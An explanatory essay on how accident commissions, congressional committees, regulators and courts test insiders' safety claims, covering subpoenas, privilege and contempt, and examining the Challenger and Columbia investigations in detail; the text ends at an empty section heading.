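# How Accident Commissions, Congress, Regulators and Courts Test Insiders' Safety Claims: NASA, Boeing, Facebook and Frontier AI

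## What a forum needs in order to test an insider's claim

An insider claim is a statement by a current or former employee or contractor about safety inside an organisation, made with or without documents. Insiders typically say that safety work had too few people or too little money, or that managers ignored a warning, as space shuttle engineers said after the loss of Challenger in 1986. Insiders at Boeing, Facebook and the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have since made similar claims.

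Outsiders can rarely check an insider's safety claim themselves, because they haven't seen what the insider saw and the employer holds the records that would confirm or refute it. The job falls to a forum, meaning any body that hears the claim and may publish a conclusion: an accident commission, a legislative committee, a regulator or a court. How well a forum can test the claim depends on what evidence it can compel and what it exists to decide.

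### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose an employee says that a company halved its safety team, that the team had warned managers about a fault, and that the fault later hurt people because nobody was left to fix it. These are separate claims, and some may be true while others are false. For example, the company may have halved the team even if the injuries had some other cause.

The halving of the team is a safety resourcing claim, one about how many people, or how much money, time or computing power, safety work received. Payrolls, budgets and computing logs provide dated figures for testing such a claim, but the totals depend on what each side counts. An employer and a former employee can honestly give very different figures if they disagree about whether to include an engineer who spends a third of the week on testing, or computing power that managers promised but never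 delivered. A forum therefore needs the underlying records and the definitions behind them, preferably for earlier years too. These are much better evidence than a total the company compiles for the occasion.

A claim that managers ignored a warning needs evidence of what both the sender and the recipients did. An email proves that somebody sent a warning on a certain day, but it doesn't show whether the recipients understood it or what they did next. Managers may have weighed the warning and rejected it for reasons that looked sound at the time. Minutes and later messages help, but often somebody has to question the managers.

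The causal claim is the hardest to test. A forum must first work out how the harm came about, usually with technical experts, and then judge whether more staff or money would have prevented it. Company records don't contain the answer to that second question. If the insider is predicting an accident that hasn't happened, the forum has no event to reconstruct and can only confirm the staffing levels and the warnings.

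### Getting records

Most inquiries start with a letter, which anyone can send and the recipient can lawfully decline to answer. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes informal contacts and voluntary answers as the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. Under a federal false-statement statute, a person who wilfully misleads a committee's investigation faces up to five years in prison, even without having taken an oath. The weakness of a letter is that the employer chooses which records to send and how to count its staff.

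A subpoena removes some of that choice. It is a legal order to hand over records or give testimony, with penalties for refusal. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas. So can regulators and state attorneys general where a statute gives them the power, and their investigative subpoenas need no lawsuit. Once somebody has sued, discovery begins: each side must give the other relevant records and answer questions, and the lawyers can subpoena outsiders as well. (Shareholders of some companies also have a narrower right to inspect certain records before suing.)

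If someone refuses a regulator's subpoena, the regulator generally has to ask a judge to enforce it, and the recipient risks fines or jail for contempt of court only by defying the judge's order. In a lawsuit, a judge is already in charge of the case. If a party disobeys a discovery order, federal rules let the judge treat the disputed fact as established against that party, and Congress has no comparable power. When the claim is about resourcing, an employer that hides its headcount may therefore lose the point altogether.

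Employers can lawfully withhold some information. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. An employer can't use it to hide a headcount, because it covers the communication and not the underlying facts, but can use it to withhold a law firm's internal review of a safety complaint, which may be the best single account of what happened. Courts and regulators generally respect the privilege, while congressional committees hold that they may accept or reject it. The House Science Committee took that position in a July 2026 letter. The law firm King & Spalding discusses the letter in *Quite a Privilege*, writing that private entities' common-law privileges "do not automatically limit Congress's access to information". The Supreme Court remarked in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long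 kept such privileges. The Congressional Research Service considers the significance of that remark unclear, and in practice committees and subpoena recipients tend to negotiate.

Trade secrecy gives a company weaker protection. A judge can let the other side's lawyers see a secret document but forbid them to publish it, so the public may never learn what it says. The Trade Secrets Act restrains federal officials from disclosing confidential business information, but its legislative history gives no sign that Congress meant to bind itself. A committee may accept redactions, or send a willing company a "friendly subpoena" to give it a legal basis for handing material over. Committees control their own records and can publish them, so the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), advises clients to assume that anything they give Congress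 will become public.

Some useful records are held by third parties, such as a bank, an auditor or a supplier of computing power. A committee can subpoena the third party directly. The employer may then sue the third party to block the handover, but it generally cannot sue to block a subpoena that names the employer itself.

### Questioning people and inspecting premises

Records seldom show why a manager did nothing, so a forum needs to question people. At a congressional hearing, witnesses often testify under oath while members take turns asking questions. A deposition, which is sworn questioning on the record outside the courtroom, usually draws out more. Either side in a lawsuit can demand one. In Congress, committee lawyers can conduct depositions in private. For 2025 and 2026, the House gave deposition power to every standing committee except Rules, but only some Senate committees have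 it. Committee staff also hold transcribed interviews, which are usually voluntary and often not under oath.

A witness who wilfully lies under oath about something material commits perjury, but if the lie is told to a congressional committee, the committee must also have followed certain formalities. A quorum must be present when the witness testifies, normally two members in the House and one in the Senate. If only staff are present, the committee must have deposition authority and have formally used it. The false-statement statute covers much of what perjury law does not, but the Justice Department alone decides whether to prosecute either offence.

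The Fifth Amendment lets a witness refuse to give answers that could help a prosecutor. Corporations have not had this privilege since a 1906 Supreme Court decision, and even an individual can't withhold an existing document merely because its contents are incriminating, unless handing it over would itself reveal something incriminating. The privilege therefore hardly affects the testing of a claim about budgets, but it directly affects the testing of a claim about what an executive knew. A committee can compel the testimony by obtaining a court order that grants the witness immunity, if a majority of the chamber or two-thirds of the committee votes to seek one. Prosecutors then may not use the testimony or anything derived from it against the witness, except in a case of perjury or contempt over that testimony.

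Regulators hold most of the power to inspect. Where a statute allows it, inspectors can enter a workplace, look at equipment and read records, which makes it harder for the employer to control what they see. If the owner refuses, they generally need a warrant, though closely regulated industries have less room to object, and a licensed business that refuses may risk its licence. Congress has little power to inspect. The Senate's Special Committee on Aging may authorise staff to "inspect locations, facilities, or systems of records", but that rule doesn't require private owners to let them in.

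Accident investigators sometimes promise witnesses confidentiality instead of threatening them with penalties. A statement given on that promise is called a privileged witness statement. The promise can get a frightened employee to speak openly when a subpoena would only make them cautious. But outsiders must then take the investigators' word for what the witness said, and a witness who declines to talk has not violated any order.

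### Who controls a congressional subpoena

The majority party normally controls a committee's subpoenas, because it supplies the chair and has the votes. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) describes how the rules differ between the chambers in the Congress of 2025 and 2026. Most House chairs can issue a subpoena on their own authority, many of them after telling or consulting the ranking member, the committee's senior minority member. The chair of Energy and Commerce must notify the ranking member first and, where practicable, consult 72 hours ahead. A few House committees, including Veterans' Affairs, require a vote.

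In the Senate, most committee chairs need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. On the Commerce Committee, the ranking member's silence for 72 hours counts as consent. The Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee is the main exception, since its chair needs only to give notice. A Senate ranking member can therefore delay a subpoena but can't stop one if the majority's members vote together. Nobody knows how often this happens, because neither the House nor the Senate requires committees to announce their subpoenas.

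*Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) describes other means available to minority members, including collecting information from alternative sources and publishing minority reports. One federal statute lets seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, demand information without the chair's consent. The statute applies only to executive agencies, so members cannot use it to get information from a private employer.

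Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, and gain the subpoena power, on 3 January 2027. Until then, the incoming chairs can only send letters. The new committees must also adopt their own rules, though they tend to keep most of the old ones. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology and AI inquiries that members have promised.

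When a witness defies a committee, the chamber can refer the case to the Justice Department as criminal contempt, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in jail. The department can decline to prosecute, as it did after the House referred Attorney General Merrick Garland, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025). It can also seek to undo a conviction. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served a sentence for contempt in 2024, but in 2026 the department asked a court to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Clears Path for DOJ to Erase Bannon Conviction*. Even a conviction that stands punishes the witness but may not produce the documents.

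A civil suit is the better route to evidence, because the judge can order the witness to comply. The Senate has a statute for such suits and must pass a resolution to start one. The House relies on its own authorisation and on court decisions, and its legal basis is less certain. Each chamber also has an inherent power to arrest and hold a defiant witness, but neither seems to have used it since the 1930s.

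Congress can vote quickly to hold a witness in contempt, but getting the testimony takes longer. The investor Leon Black walked out of a voluntary interview in June 2026, then defied a subpoena to testify on 3 September. The House held him in contempt 13 days later, according to ABC News' *House votes to hold Leon Black in contempt of Congress in Epstein probe* (2026). A Senate committee subpoenaed Ralph de la Torre, then head of a hospital company, in July 2024, and the Senate voted unanimously for contempt that September. De la Torre sued to quash the subpoena, lost, and appealed in October 2025, more than 14 months after the subpoena was issued, according to Gibson Dunn's *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2026). Some case law also suggests that House subpoenas expire when a Congress ends, which gives a witness subpoenaed late in the two-year term a reason to stall.

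### What each forum is trying to decide

What a forum finds out depends on its purpose as well as its powers. A forum asks the questions that serve its purpose, and those may not include whether an insider's claim is true.

An accident commission or safety board looks for the cause of a failure, so it routinely assesses causal claims. It may trace a broken part back to a tight budget, or it may explain the failure entirely in technical terms and not examine the budget. It can start work only after an accident. A permanent board has powers set by statute, while a one-off commission has whatever powers its founders could give it.

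Congress investigates to legislate and to oversee how laws work. Courts interpret that purpose broadly, so a committee could investigate staffing at a private company if Congress could plausibly pass a law about it. But a committee may not use subpoenas to "try" anyone for wrongdoing, and its witnesses have no right to cross-examine one another or present evidence. It can publish a damning set of emails without ever settling whose account of them is right. In the litigation over President Nixon's White House tapes, a federal appeals court reasoned that legislative judgments don't normally depend on "precise reconstruction of past events", but an insider who wants vindication needs that kind of reconstruction.

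A regulator checks whether a company has complied with the rules. If no rule sets a minimum for safety staffing, the size of the safety team matters only indirectly, for instance if the company misstated it to investors.

Courts decide liability, and they answer a safety question only when the outcome of a case depends on it. In a retaliation complaint, for example, a worker claims that the employer punished them for reporting a problem. Many American whistleblower laws require the worker to show a reasonable belief that the problem existed, so the worker can win without anyone deciding whether the warning was correct.

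### When a forum has reached a finding

A finding is a conclusion of fact that a forum publishes. Time to finding is the number of days or months from the accident or public disclosure to the first finding. It should appear with the date the inquiry opened, because a forum that took two years may have investigated the whole time or only for the last six months. The first finding may also be partial. For example, a preliminary report may establish what broke before the inquiry determines why.

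Much of what makes the news before a forum reaches a finding is weaker evidence than a finding. Testimony at a hearing may be mistaken or contradicted by the next witness, and the panel doesn't have to resolve the conflict. A complaint that opens a lawsuit contains one side's allegations. If the defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes for the sake of argument that the factual allegations are true, so a headline that a case is "going forward" often doesn't mean that anyone has tested them. A settlement ends the dispute before anyone rules on it, often with no admission of fault. Even an agreed statement of facts reflects what the company was willing to concede in a negotiation.

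A congressional committee's report counts as a finding when it draws conclusions of fact, even if the majority's staff wrote it alone. It helps to know whether the minority joined the report, because the majority can issue one without persuading a judge or the other party.

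## The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster, where rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the gap between two segments. Morton Thiokol made the booster motors for NASA. The night before the launch, Thiokol engineers argued in a conference call with NASA that cold O-rings might not seal in time, and the company advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C). Its managers then left the line to confer, came back and recommended a launch. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection.

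The country learned of it through a presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, a former attorney general and secretary of state. Its members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride and the physicist Richard Feynman.

### A commission without subpoena power

President Reagan created the commission on 3 February with Executive Order 12546 (Reagan Library, 1986). He asked it to determine the probable cause of the accident and make recommendations, and gave it 120 days to deliver its final report. He also directed the heads of executive agencies to supply the information it required, as far as the law allowed. The order gave the commission no subpoena power and put no duty on private companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe* (1986), a White House spokesman said Reagan was prepared to grant subpoena power if the commission needed it.

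Reagan seems never to have given the commission subpoena power. Appendix A of the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes the commission's activities and mentions neither a subpoena nor a later grant of that power. It's also unclear whether Reagan could have granted it alone. Congress gave the commission on President Kennedy's assassination its subpoena power through *Senate Joint Resolution 137* (1963). According to PolicyRisk's legal summary, *Powers of Commission*, Congress has since provided subpoena power in advance for a future commission on a human space flight accident.

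### How the engineers' objection came out

The commission at first oversaw NASA's own investigation. That changed after a closed session on 10 February, when Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project, volunteered that there had been a discussion before the launch about the cold and the O-rings. Rogers asked whether Thiokol had recommended against launching and never changed its mind. McDonald answered that it had changed its mind, and that he didn't know what data the managers in Utah had looked at because he had been in Florida.

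Rogers arranged for the people on the call to appear at another closed session, at Kennedy Space Center on 14 February. According to the Rogers Commission's published transcript, he first told them that the meeting was informal and that nobody needed to take an oath. A few minutes later he changed his mind, because the commission had sworn in its other witnesses and an exception "may in retrospect look a little odd". Nine Thiokol employees, who had come without a subpoena, then took the oath.

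Nobody had recorded the conference call. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, said that about 30 people had taken part and that he had made notes. The commissioners asked him for a copy, and Rogers wanted everyone else's notes too, in case the accounts differed. Thiokol had left the line during the half hour in which it reversed its position, so only the people in the room in Utah could describe that discussion.

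One of them was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had worked on the seals for more than five years. He testified that he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had kept arguing until they saw that they were getting nowhere. Nobody asked for his vote on the final recommendation. He also admitted that he had no data to support his position when NASA asked for it, which hurt his side of the argument. A first-person account published by the Online Ethics Center adds that a senior manager, Jerry Mason, told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

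Rogers was about to move on without McDonald's testimony when McDonald said that, since he had caused the meeting, he would like to testify. He said that he had refused to sign the launch recommendation, which had to be faxed from Utah instead. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, asked whether it was accurate to infer that NASA officials had pressured him, and McDonald replied, "That is an accurate inference, yes."

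On the day of the accident, NASA followed its contingency plan and told its centres to impound all relevant data, and the centres passed the instruction on to the contractors, including Thiokol. Thiokol's order therefore came from its customer. The order covered only the motor that had flown, so it might not have covered older test data on the O-rings, which would matter a great deal to any claim that the company had ignored warnings. The commissioners noticed the gap during the session and asked NASA to have its contractors preserve that data as well, and a NASA manager agreed on the spot.

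Boisjoly had brought his own papers, a 22-page exhibit that opened with notes he had written the day before. His most damaging document was an earlier memo, from July 1985, in which he warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering that a failure of the joint could kill people. The Rogers Commission reprinted it. Because no subpoena was involved, whoever held the memo must have consented to its release. It was stronger evidence than anyone's recollection of the call because Boisjoly wrote it six months before the accident.

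On 15 February Rogers announced that the decision-making process "may have been flawed". He asked NASA to keep the people involved in the launch decision off its internal investigating teams. Public hearings followed from 25 to 27 February. The contents list of the hearings volume from the Rogers Commission (1986) shows McDonald and Boisjoly testifying on the 25th, as they had on the 14th, and McDonald's notes about the night of 27 January became an exhibit. The commission thus heard the engineers in private first but put their accounts on the public record in the end. (The board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 promised its witnesses lasting confidentiality.)

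### Why Thiokol cooperated

One explanation for all this is that the President's backing, and the fact that the body under investigation was a government agency, did the work of a subpoena. For NASA that is mostly convincing. Reagan could give NASA orders, and everybody knew that Rogers could reach Reagan. Thomas Reinhardt, the commission's executive secretary, recalls in The Days Forward's *Challenger Investigation Commission* (2021) that Rogers stormed out of a NASA briefing to telephone the President, and that the commission's job had changed from overseeing the investigation to conducting it by the time the call ended. (Reinhardt puts this earlier than the commission's own chronology does, so the date at least is doubtful.)

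But NASA's cooperation had limits. The commissioners wrote in the preface to their report that NASA had at first appeared to be withholding information from the public. Although several NASA officials had been on the call, a contractor's employee stood up and told the commission about it.

Thiokol's cooperation is harder to explain this way, because Reagan's order didn't bind a private company. Its executives could have refused to send documents or witnesses, at least until somebody obtained a subpoena. Instead, by the company's own account, they met Keel early on, promised full support and advised employees to tell the truth. The White House's offer of subpoena power may have encouraged them, but a more immediate reason was probably commercial. Thiokol had an exclusive contract to supply the booster motors, so it had much more to lose by refusing than a company that sold nothing to the government.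 It was already impounding records because NASA had told it to.

Thiokol's dependence on NASA also worked against its engineers. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. After the engineers testified, Thiokol moved some of them away from day-to-day contact with NASA. In court papers, Boisjoly quoted the company's president as saying the engineers were "being somewhat critical of NASA" and that moving them was in everyone's interest. The contract helps to explain both why the company cooperated with the commission and why it sidelined the people who had given the commission its most important evidence.

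Neither the contract nor the President explains why McDonald told the commission about the objection to the launch on 10 February. A subpoena might not have revealed the objection either, at least not so soon, because the commission could hardly have demanded records of something it had never heard of, and the call was not recorded. Asking every NASA witness under oath whether anyone had opposed the launch would probably have worked eventually, but because McDonald spoke up, the commission did not have to think of that question.

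### The evidence and the finding on safety staff

The commission interviewed more than 160 people and held more than 35 panel sessions, which produced almost 12,000 pages of transcript. Its hearings added 2,800 pages. It also collected almost 6,300 documents, totaling more than 122,000 pages. Keel set out to recruit 15 experienced investigators, while more than 1,300 NASA employees worked on the investigation, with support from over 1,600 people at other agencies and over 3,100 at NASA's contractors.

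That imbalance worried Senator Ernest Hollings, who had served on presidential commissions himself. At a hearing on 18 February, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space Shuttle Accident* (1986), he said that such commissions typically receive "what the particular agency will bring to you". He wanted 15 or 16 investigators at the launch site, the NASA centres and the Thiokol plant, eating lunch with the staff. Rogers conceded that the commission would have to rely largely on data NASA collected, since there was no other reasonable way to get it, but insisted that the commission would draw its own conclusions. In March he brought in independent specialists in solid rocket motors to check the tests that NASA and Thiokol were running, so the commission could verify what it was told about the physical cause of the accident.

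In a chapter headed "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission remarked that many hours of testimony had passed without any mention of NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call. The commission found that staff cuts at NASA headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had seriously limited safety, reliability and quality assurance work. Marshall's safety workforce had been shrinking while the number of flights increased. The chief engineer at headquarters had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another a tenth of his time on its flight safety. The safety offices at Marshall and Kennedy also reported to the managers whose work they were meant to check.

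These findings about safety resources are unusually specific, down to fractions of a person's week. But the commission doesn't seem to have been testing an insider's allegation, since McDonald and Boisjoly had complained about a launch decision, not the size of the safety office.

The record behind the chapter included interviews with 21 people about safety, reliability and quality assurance. A panel chaired by Ride also held sessions on the subject at Marshall and at Johnson Space Center. This is decent evidence of how many people did the work and whom they reported to, because the witnesses included people who ran it and NASA had the personnel figures. It is weaker evidence of why the staff shrank, because the commissioners did not think their mandate required them "to review budgetary matters" and so didn't set out to trace the cuts to decisions about money. No safety representative was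 on the call, so it is plausible that a larger safety staff would have stopped the launch, but this is a judgement that no interview could have proved.

### How long it took

The commission's report is dated 6 June 1986, so its time to finding was 129 days from the accident, or 123 days from the order that opened the inquiry. According to the Reagan Library, Reagan thanked the commissioners on 9 June for finishing "within the mandated time". The 120 days set by his order had run out on 3 June, but the report is dated exactly 120 days after the members were sworn in.

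The commission's statement of 15 February, 18 days after the accident, is better treated as a warning that a finding was coming than as the finding itself. The commission used the word "found" in it, which is a reason to date the finding that early, but it found only that the process "may have been" flawed. When senators asked Rogers three days later what the flaw was, he declined to tell them.

### Congress takes a second look

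Congress had agreed to let the commission finish first. This spared witnesses from parallel inquiries but left the committees dependent on Rogers for information. At the February hearing, Senator Donald Riegle asked for access to the transcripts of the closed sessions. Rogers refused, citing the separation of powers, and promised that everything would eventually become public.

The House Committee on Science and Technology opened its own hearings on 10 June, four days after the date on the commission's report, and held them on six days that month. In the published record, *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the acting chairman, Robert Roe, said that members did not intend to "simply rehash" the commission's work and would use it as a basis. McDonald, Boisjoly and Thompson appeared on the same panel as Thiokol's chairman and other executives.

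The committee published its own report on 29 October, 274 days after the accident. It accepted the commission's account of the physical cause. But while Rogers had stressed poor communication before the launch, the committee thought the deeper problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had known about the problems with the joint and kept flying. This was a useful correction because it shifted attention from the night before the launch to the long period in which warnings had been available. The report did not cast doubt on the engineers' central claim that they had opposed the launch.

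### Boisjoly's lawsuits

Boisjoly filed two suits against Thiokol on the first anniversary of the accident, together seeking $3 billion, according to the Deseret News' *Federal judge dismisses Boisjoly's lawsuits against Thiokol*. He filed one over harm to himself and the other under the False Claims Act, which lets a private citizen sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent bills and keep a share of any recovery. The Justice Department could have joined the second suit but decided it lacked a sufficient basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Won't Join Thiokol Suit*.

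A document in the litigation also revealed that the FBI was investigating Thiokol and that some Thiokol employees were acting as informants. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Probing Builder of Challenger Boosters* reported that somebody had apparently filed the document publicly by accident, and that the court sealed it soon after reporters started asking questions. Outsiders could not tell whether the investigation was related to Challenger.

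Judge David Winder (1988), in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc.*, dismissed both suits before trial. Boisjoly alleged that the company had discredited him, threatened his job and taken him off the accident investigation. Without deciding whether any of this had happened, Winder held that it would not be "outrageous" enough to count as intentional infliction of emotional distress under Utah law. The defamation claim failed because the allegations were either too vague or not damaging enough. The witness tampering claim failed because Boisjoly relied on criminal statutes that gave a private person no right to sue for damages. None of the claims Winder analysed was a retaliation complaint under a whistleblower law.

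The fraud suit failed because Winder concluded that NASA already knew about the defect. Boisjoly had cited the commission's report throughout his complaint, so Winder read the pages he cited. They showed that Thiokol had shared its test results with NASA since the 1970s, that NASA's own engineers had then raised concerns about the design of the joint, and that Thiokol had later told NASA about signs of leakage in joints recovered after launches. Winder reasoned that a company can't defraud a customer by selling it a defect the customer already knows about, so Boisjoly's evidence that NASA had been warned weakened his own case. Winder also treated the signed launch recommendation as an engineering judgement, which could not be true or false in the way that a fraud claim requires, and NASA had pressed for it after hearing the engineers' concerns.

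## The board that investigated the loss of Columbia, 2003

NASA lost a second space shuttle on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up over Texas while returning from a 16-day mission, killing all seven people aboard. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and broken open the front edge of the left wing, letting superheated air into it during re-entry.

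As with Challenger, insiders had worried beforehand. Engineers wanted satellite pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers decided the foam didn't threaten the flight and never made an urgent request for them. At a hearing on 14 May, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space Shuttle Columbia Investigation* (2006), NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, conceded that this was "clearly the wrong judgment".

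### A board that NASA appointed

About 90 minutes after Mission Control lost contact with the shuttle, O'Keefe activated an investigation board under a contingency plan that NASA had written after Challenger. The plan reserved seven seats for the holders of particular government posts, such as the Air Force's chief of safety, and only one of the seven was a NASA official. O'Keefe chose Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, as chairman. The board's timetable was 60 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed*.

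On 6 February, Democrats on the House Science Committee objected to the board's charter and asked President Bush for one like that of the Rogers Commission, which had answered to the President. O'Keefe amended the charter the same day. Representative Bart Gordon, a senior Democrat on the committee, wrote in a letter that SpaceNews (2003) published that the change was "a step in the right direction" but not enough.

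Republicans then joined the criticism at a joint House and Senate hearing on 12 February. The Science Committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said the charter's words "simply do not guarantee the independence" that O'Keefe had promised, according to the American Institute of Physics report *First Hearing on Shuttle Columbia Accident* (2003). Members wanted the deadline extended and the findings sent directly to the President and Congress. O'Keefe dropped the schedule and removed "any reference of NASA oversight or review" of the board's work, according to *NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003).

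O'Keefe signed the final version on 18 February. Fox News' *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA* reported that it gave the board authority over the NASA staff who helped it and let it hire people from elsewhere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's own account, *The Investigation* (2003), gives Congress a smaller role. It says Gehman and his colleagues had proposed a rewrite in their first week because they wanted their own staff, budget and records, and the right to release the report to everyone at the same time. Both accounts are probably true, and O'Keefe would have found it hard to refuse the board while both parties in Congress were making similar demands.

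Gehman could now appoint members, and he added five from outside NASA and the rest of the government, including Sally Ride, who had served on the Rogers Commission. That brought the board to 13 members, with a staff of more than 120. Congress provided $50 million for the investigation and the recovery of debris. NASA kept the accounts, but Gehman decided how to spend the board's money.

On 25 February, Gehman asked O'Keefe to take the senior managers responsible for Columbia's flight off the investigation. O'Keefe refused three days later, saying that people would see this as prejudging the facts, but changed his mind within the week. NASA's head of safety, who had been a non-voting member of the board, also went back to his normal job.

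These changes didn't satisfy two former chairmen of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates airline crashes. Jim Hall and James Burnett told Defense Daily that NASA should not be running an inquiry into its own accident, and the publication compared the arrangement to an airline choosing the panel that investigates its crash. Hall had raised the problem in 1994, when NASA asked for comments on its contingency plan. He offered to have the safety board lead any future shuttle investigation, and warned that a board NASA set up would "always be a NASA Review Board" to Congress and the public, however hard NASA tried to make it independent. NASA kept its plan. (In February 2003 the safety board would have been an awkward substitute, since two of its five seats were vacant, including the chairman's.)

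The final report concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". This criticism is good evidence that the revised charter worked, but it doesn't vindicate the original plan, which would have given NASA a say over the board's work. It also doesn't fully answer Hall's concern about whether outsiders could trust the result, which depended partly on how much of the evidence they could see.

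### A promise in place of an oath

Unlike the Rogers Commission, Gehman's board did not swear in its most important witnesses or publish what they said. In roughly 200 interviews, people gave voluntary, unsworn statements on a promise of confidentiality. Investigators recorded and transcribed each interview, and the witness signed the transcript to confirm it was accurate. Only the 13 board members and a few authorised staff could read the transcripts. NASA's inspector general could ask to sit in on the board's other proceedings but was barred from the interviews.

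The board took the method from the Air Force and Navy safety centres, whose heads were both members. It reasoned that people who have made mistakes, or know about other people's, often fear losing their jobs or being prosecuted if they talk. An oath makes a false answer riskier but doesn't remove that fear. A frightened witness can still give a true but unhelpful answer, and will probably not volunteer a suspicion that nobody asked about. Spaceflight Now's *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public* (2003) quotes Gehman as saying that the promise of confidentiality would bring out things witnesses "wouldn't say in public", and that the Rogers Commission could never have got as deep.

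The Challenger case supports both sides of this argument. Thiokol sidelined engineers who testified, but McDonald and Boisjoly had talked anyway. Gehman's claim is plausible for the many people less brave than McDonald, but nobody outside can test it, because that would require comparing what witnesses told the board in private with what they would have said in public.

Witnesses can use confidential statements to settle scores, so Gehman said that nothing from an interview would go into the report unless the board could corroborate it. If a witness said that a meeting had been a sham where people weren't free to speak, the board would look for other evidence and show the public that instead. Somebody who was merely angry with the boss could say so, Gehman said, but "that doesn't mean it's going to make it into our report".

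This rule is sensible and protects the people whom a witness accuses. But it might also keep a true claim out of the report if only one person knew about it and nobody had written anything down. Readers of the report can't tell how often that happened.

### What Congress was allowed to read

Gehman first told senior members of the House Science Committee that the board would share what witnesses had said, then wrote that it would not. In a statement carried by SpaceNews, Gordon argued that Congress couldn't judge the board's conclusions without the material behind them. He said Congress routinely handled national security secrets and could keep these statements confidential too. Returning to the earlier dispute, he called letting NASA appoint the board the "original mistake" and said that withholding the interviews would make people suspect something was being hidden.

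Gordon's argument was stronger. The board wanted secrecy so that publicity wouldn't frighten witnesses, but a few members of Congress could read a transcript without publishing it. At the May hearing, Senator Ernest Hollings asked Gehman whether he had promised anyone confidentiality. Gehman said that he had, but that the committee might still see the statements, and that their staffs were negotiating.

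They reached an agreement on 12 and 13 June, which SpaceNews' *Agreement Reached With Gehman Board* (2003) reproduces in full. The chairman and ranking member of the House Science Committee could read every statement unredacted, and could extend access to other committee members and to four professional staff each. Staff had to read the statements at the board's offices. If a member wanted a copy, someone from the board would deliver it by hand, wait while the member read it and take it back. Readers could make handwritten notes but couldn't show them to anyone outside the agreement, and nobody could publish anything that would identify a witness. The Senate Commerce Committee accepted identical terms.

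The House committee gave up very little in principle. In its letter, it insisted that it had a right to everything the board held, that only executive privilege could have blocked its access, and that it could still subpoena witnesses and documents. In practice, a small group of elected officials and their staff could now check the board's work against the interviews, while everyone else had to trust either the board or that group.

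### The findings on money and staff

The safety resourcing claims were much easier for outsiders to check, because the board based its findings on records it requested from NASA. Investigators sent more than 600 written requests, each signed by a board member, who accepted NASA's answer or sent the request back. The board's account of its methods mentions no subpoena, and O'Keefe told senators that NASA had denied the board nothing. The board found it unacceptable to keep its files on a database that NASA owned, so the Justice Department set up a separate one.

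In *Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board calculated that the shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, while NASA's budget as a whole had lost 13%. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The number of civil servants working on the shuttle at NASA headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

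All of these figures came from NASA's own offices, and the board didn't need a confidential witness to get them. An analyst from the Congressional Research Service also explained at a public hearing how NASA and Congress had moved money out of the shuttle budget, often to pay for the space station.

The workforce figures cover everyone who worked on the shuttle, though, not just safety staff. Part of the fall in the budget probably reflects Congress's cancellation of a new rocket motor, which has little to do with how many people were checking each flight. A 1994 review found that the early staff cuts came mostly from efficiencies and did not significantly harm the programme.

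The board used the same kind of evidence to assess the independence of safety staff. The Rogers Commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and each space flight centre kept a safety organisation that reported to the centre's director.

Insiders had complained about the cuts years before the accident. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton about a plan to stop using a team of NASA engineers to double-check the contractor's work. Garcia called the plan the biggest threat to crew safety since Challenger. Kennedy's director, Roy Bridges, later threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his civil service staff, especially in safety jobs. Staffing figures support their complaints about the size of the cuts, since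 the number of Kennedy civil servants on the shuttle programme fell from 1,373 to 615.

But the board didn't fully endorse Garcia's prediction. It found no evidence that moving much of the work to a single contractor had by itself added technical risk, although the change had made communication harder. It wrote that there was "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safety. It believed the programme had been "operating too close to too many margins", a judgement that went beyond the payroll figures.

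### How long it took

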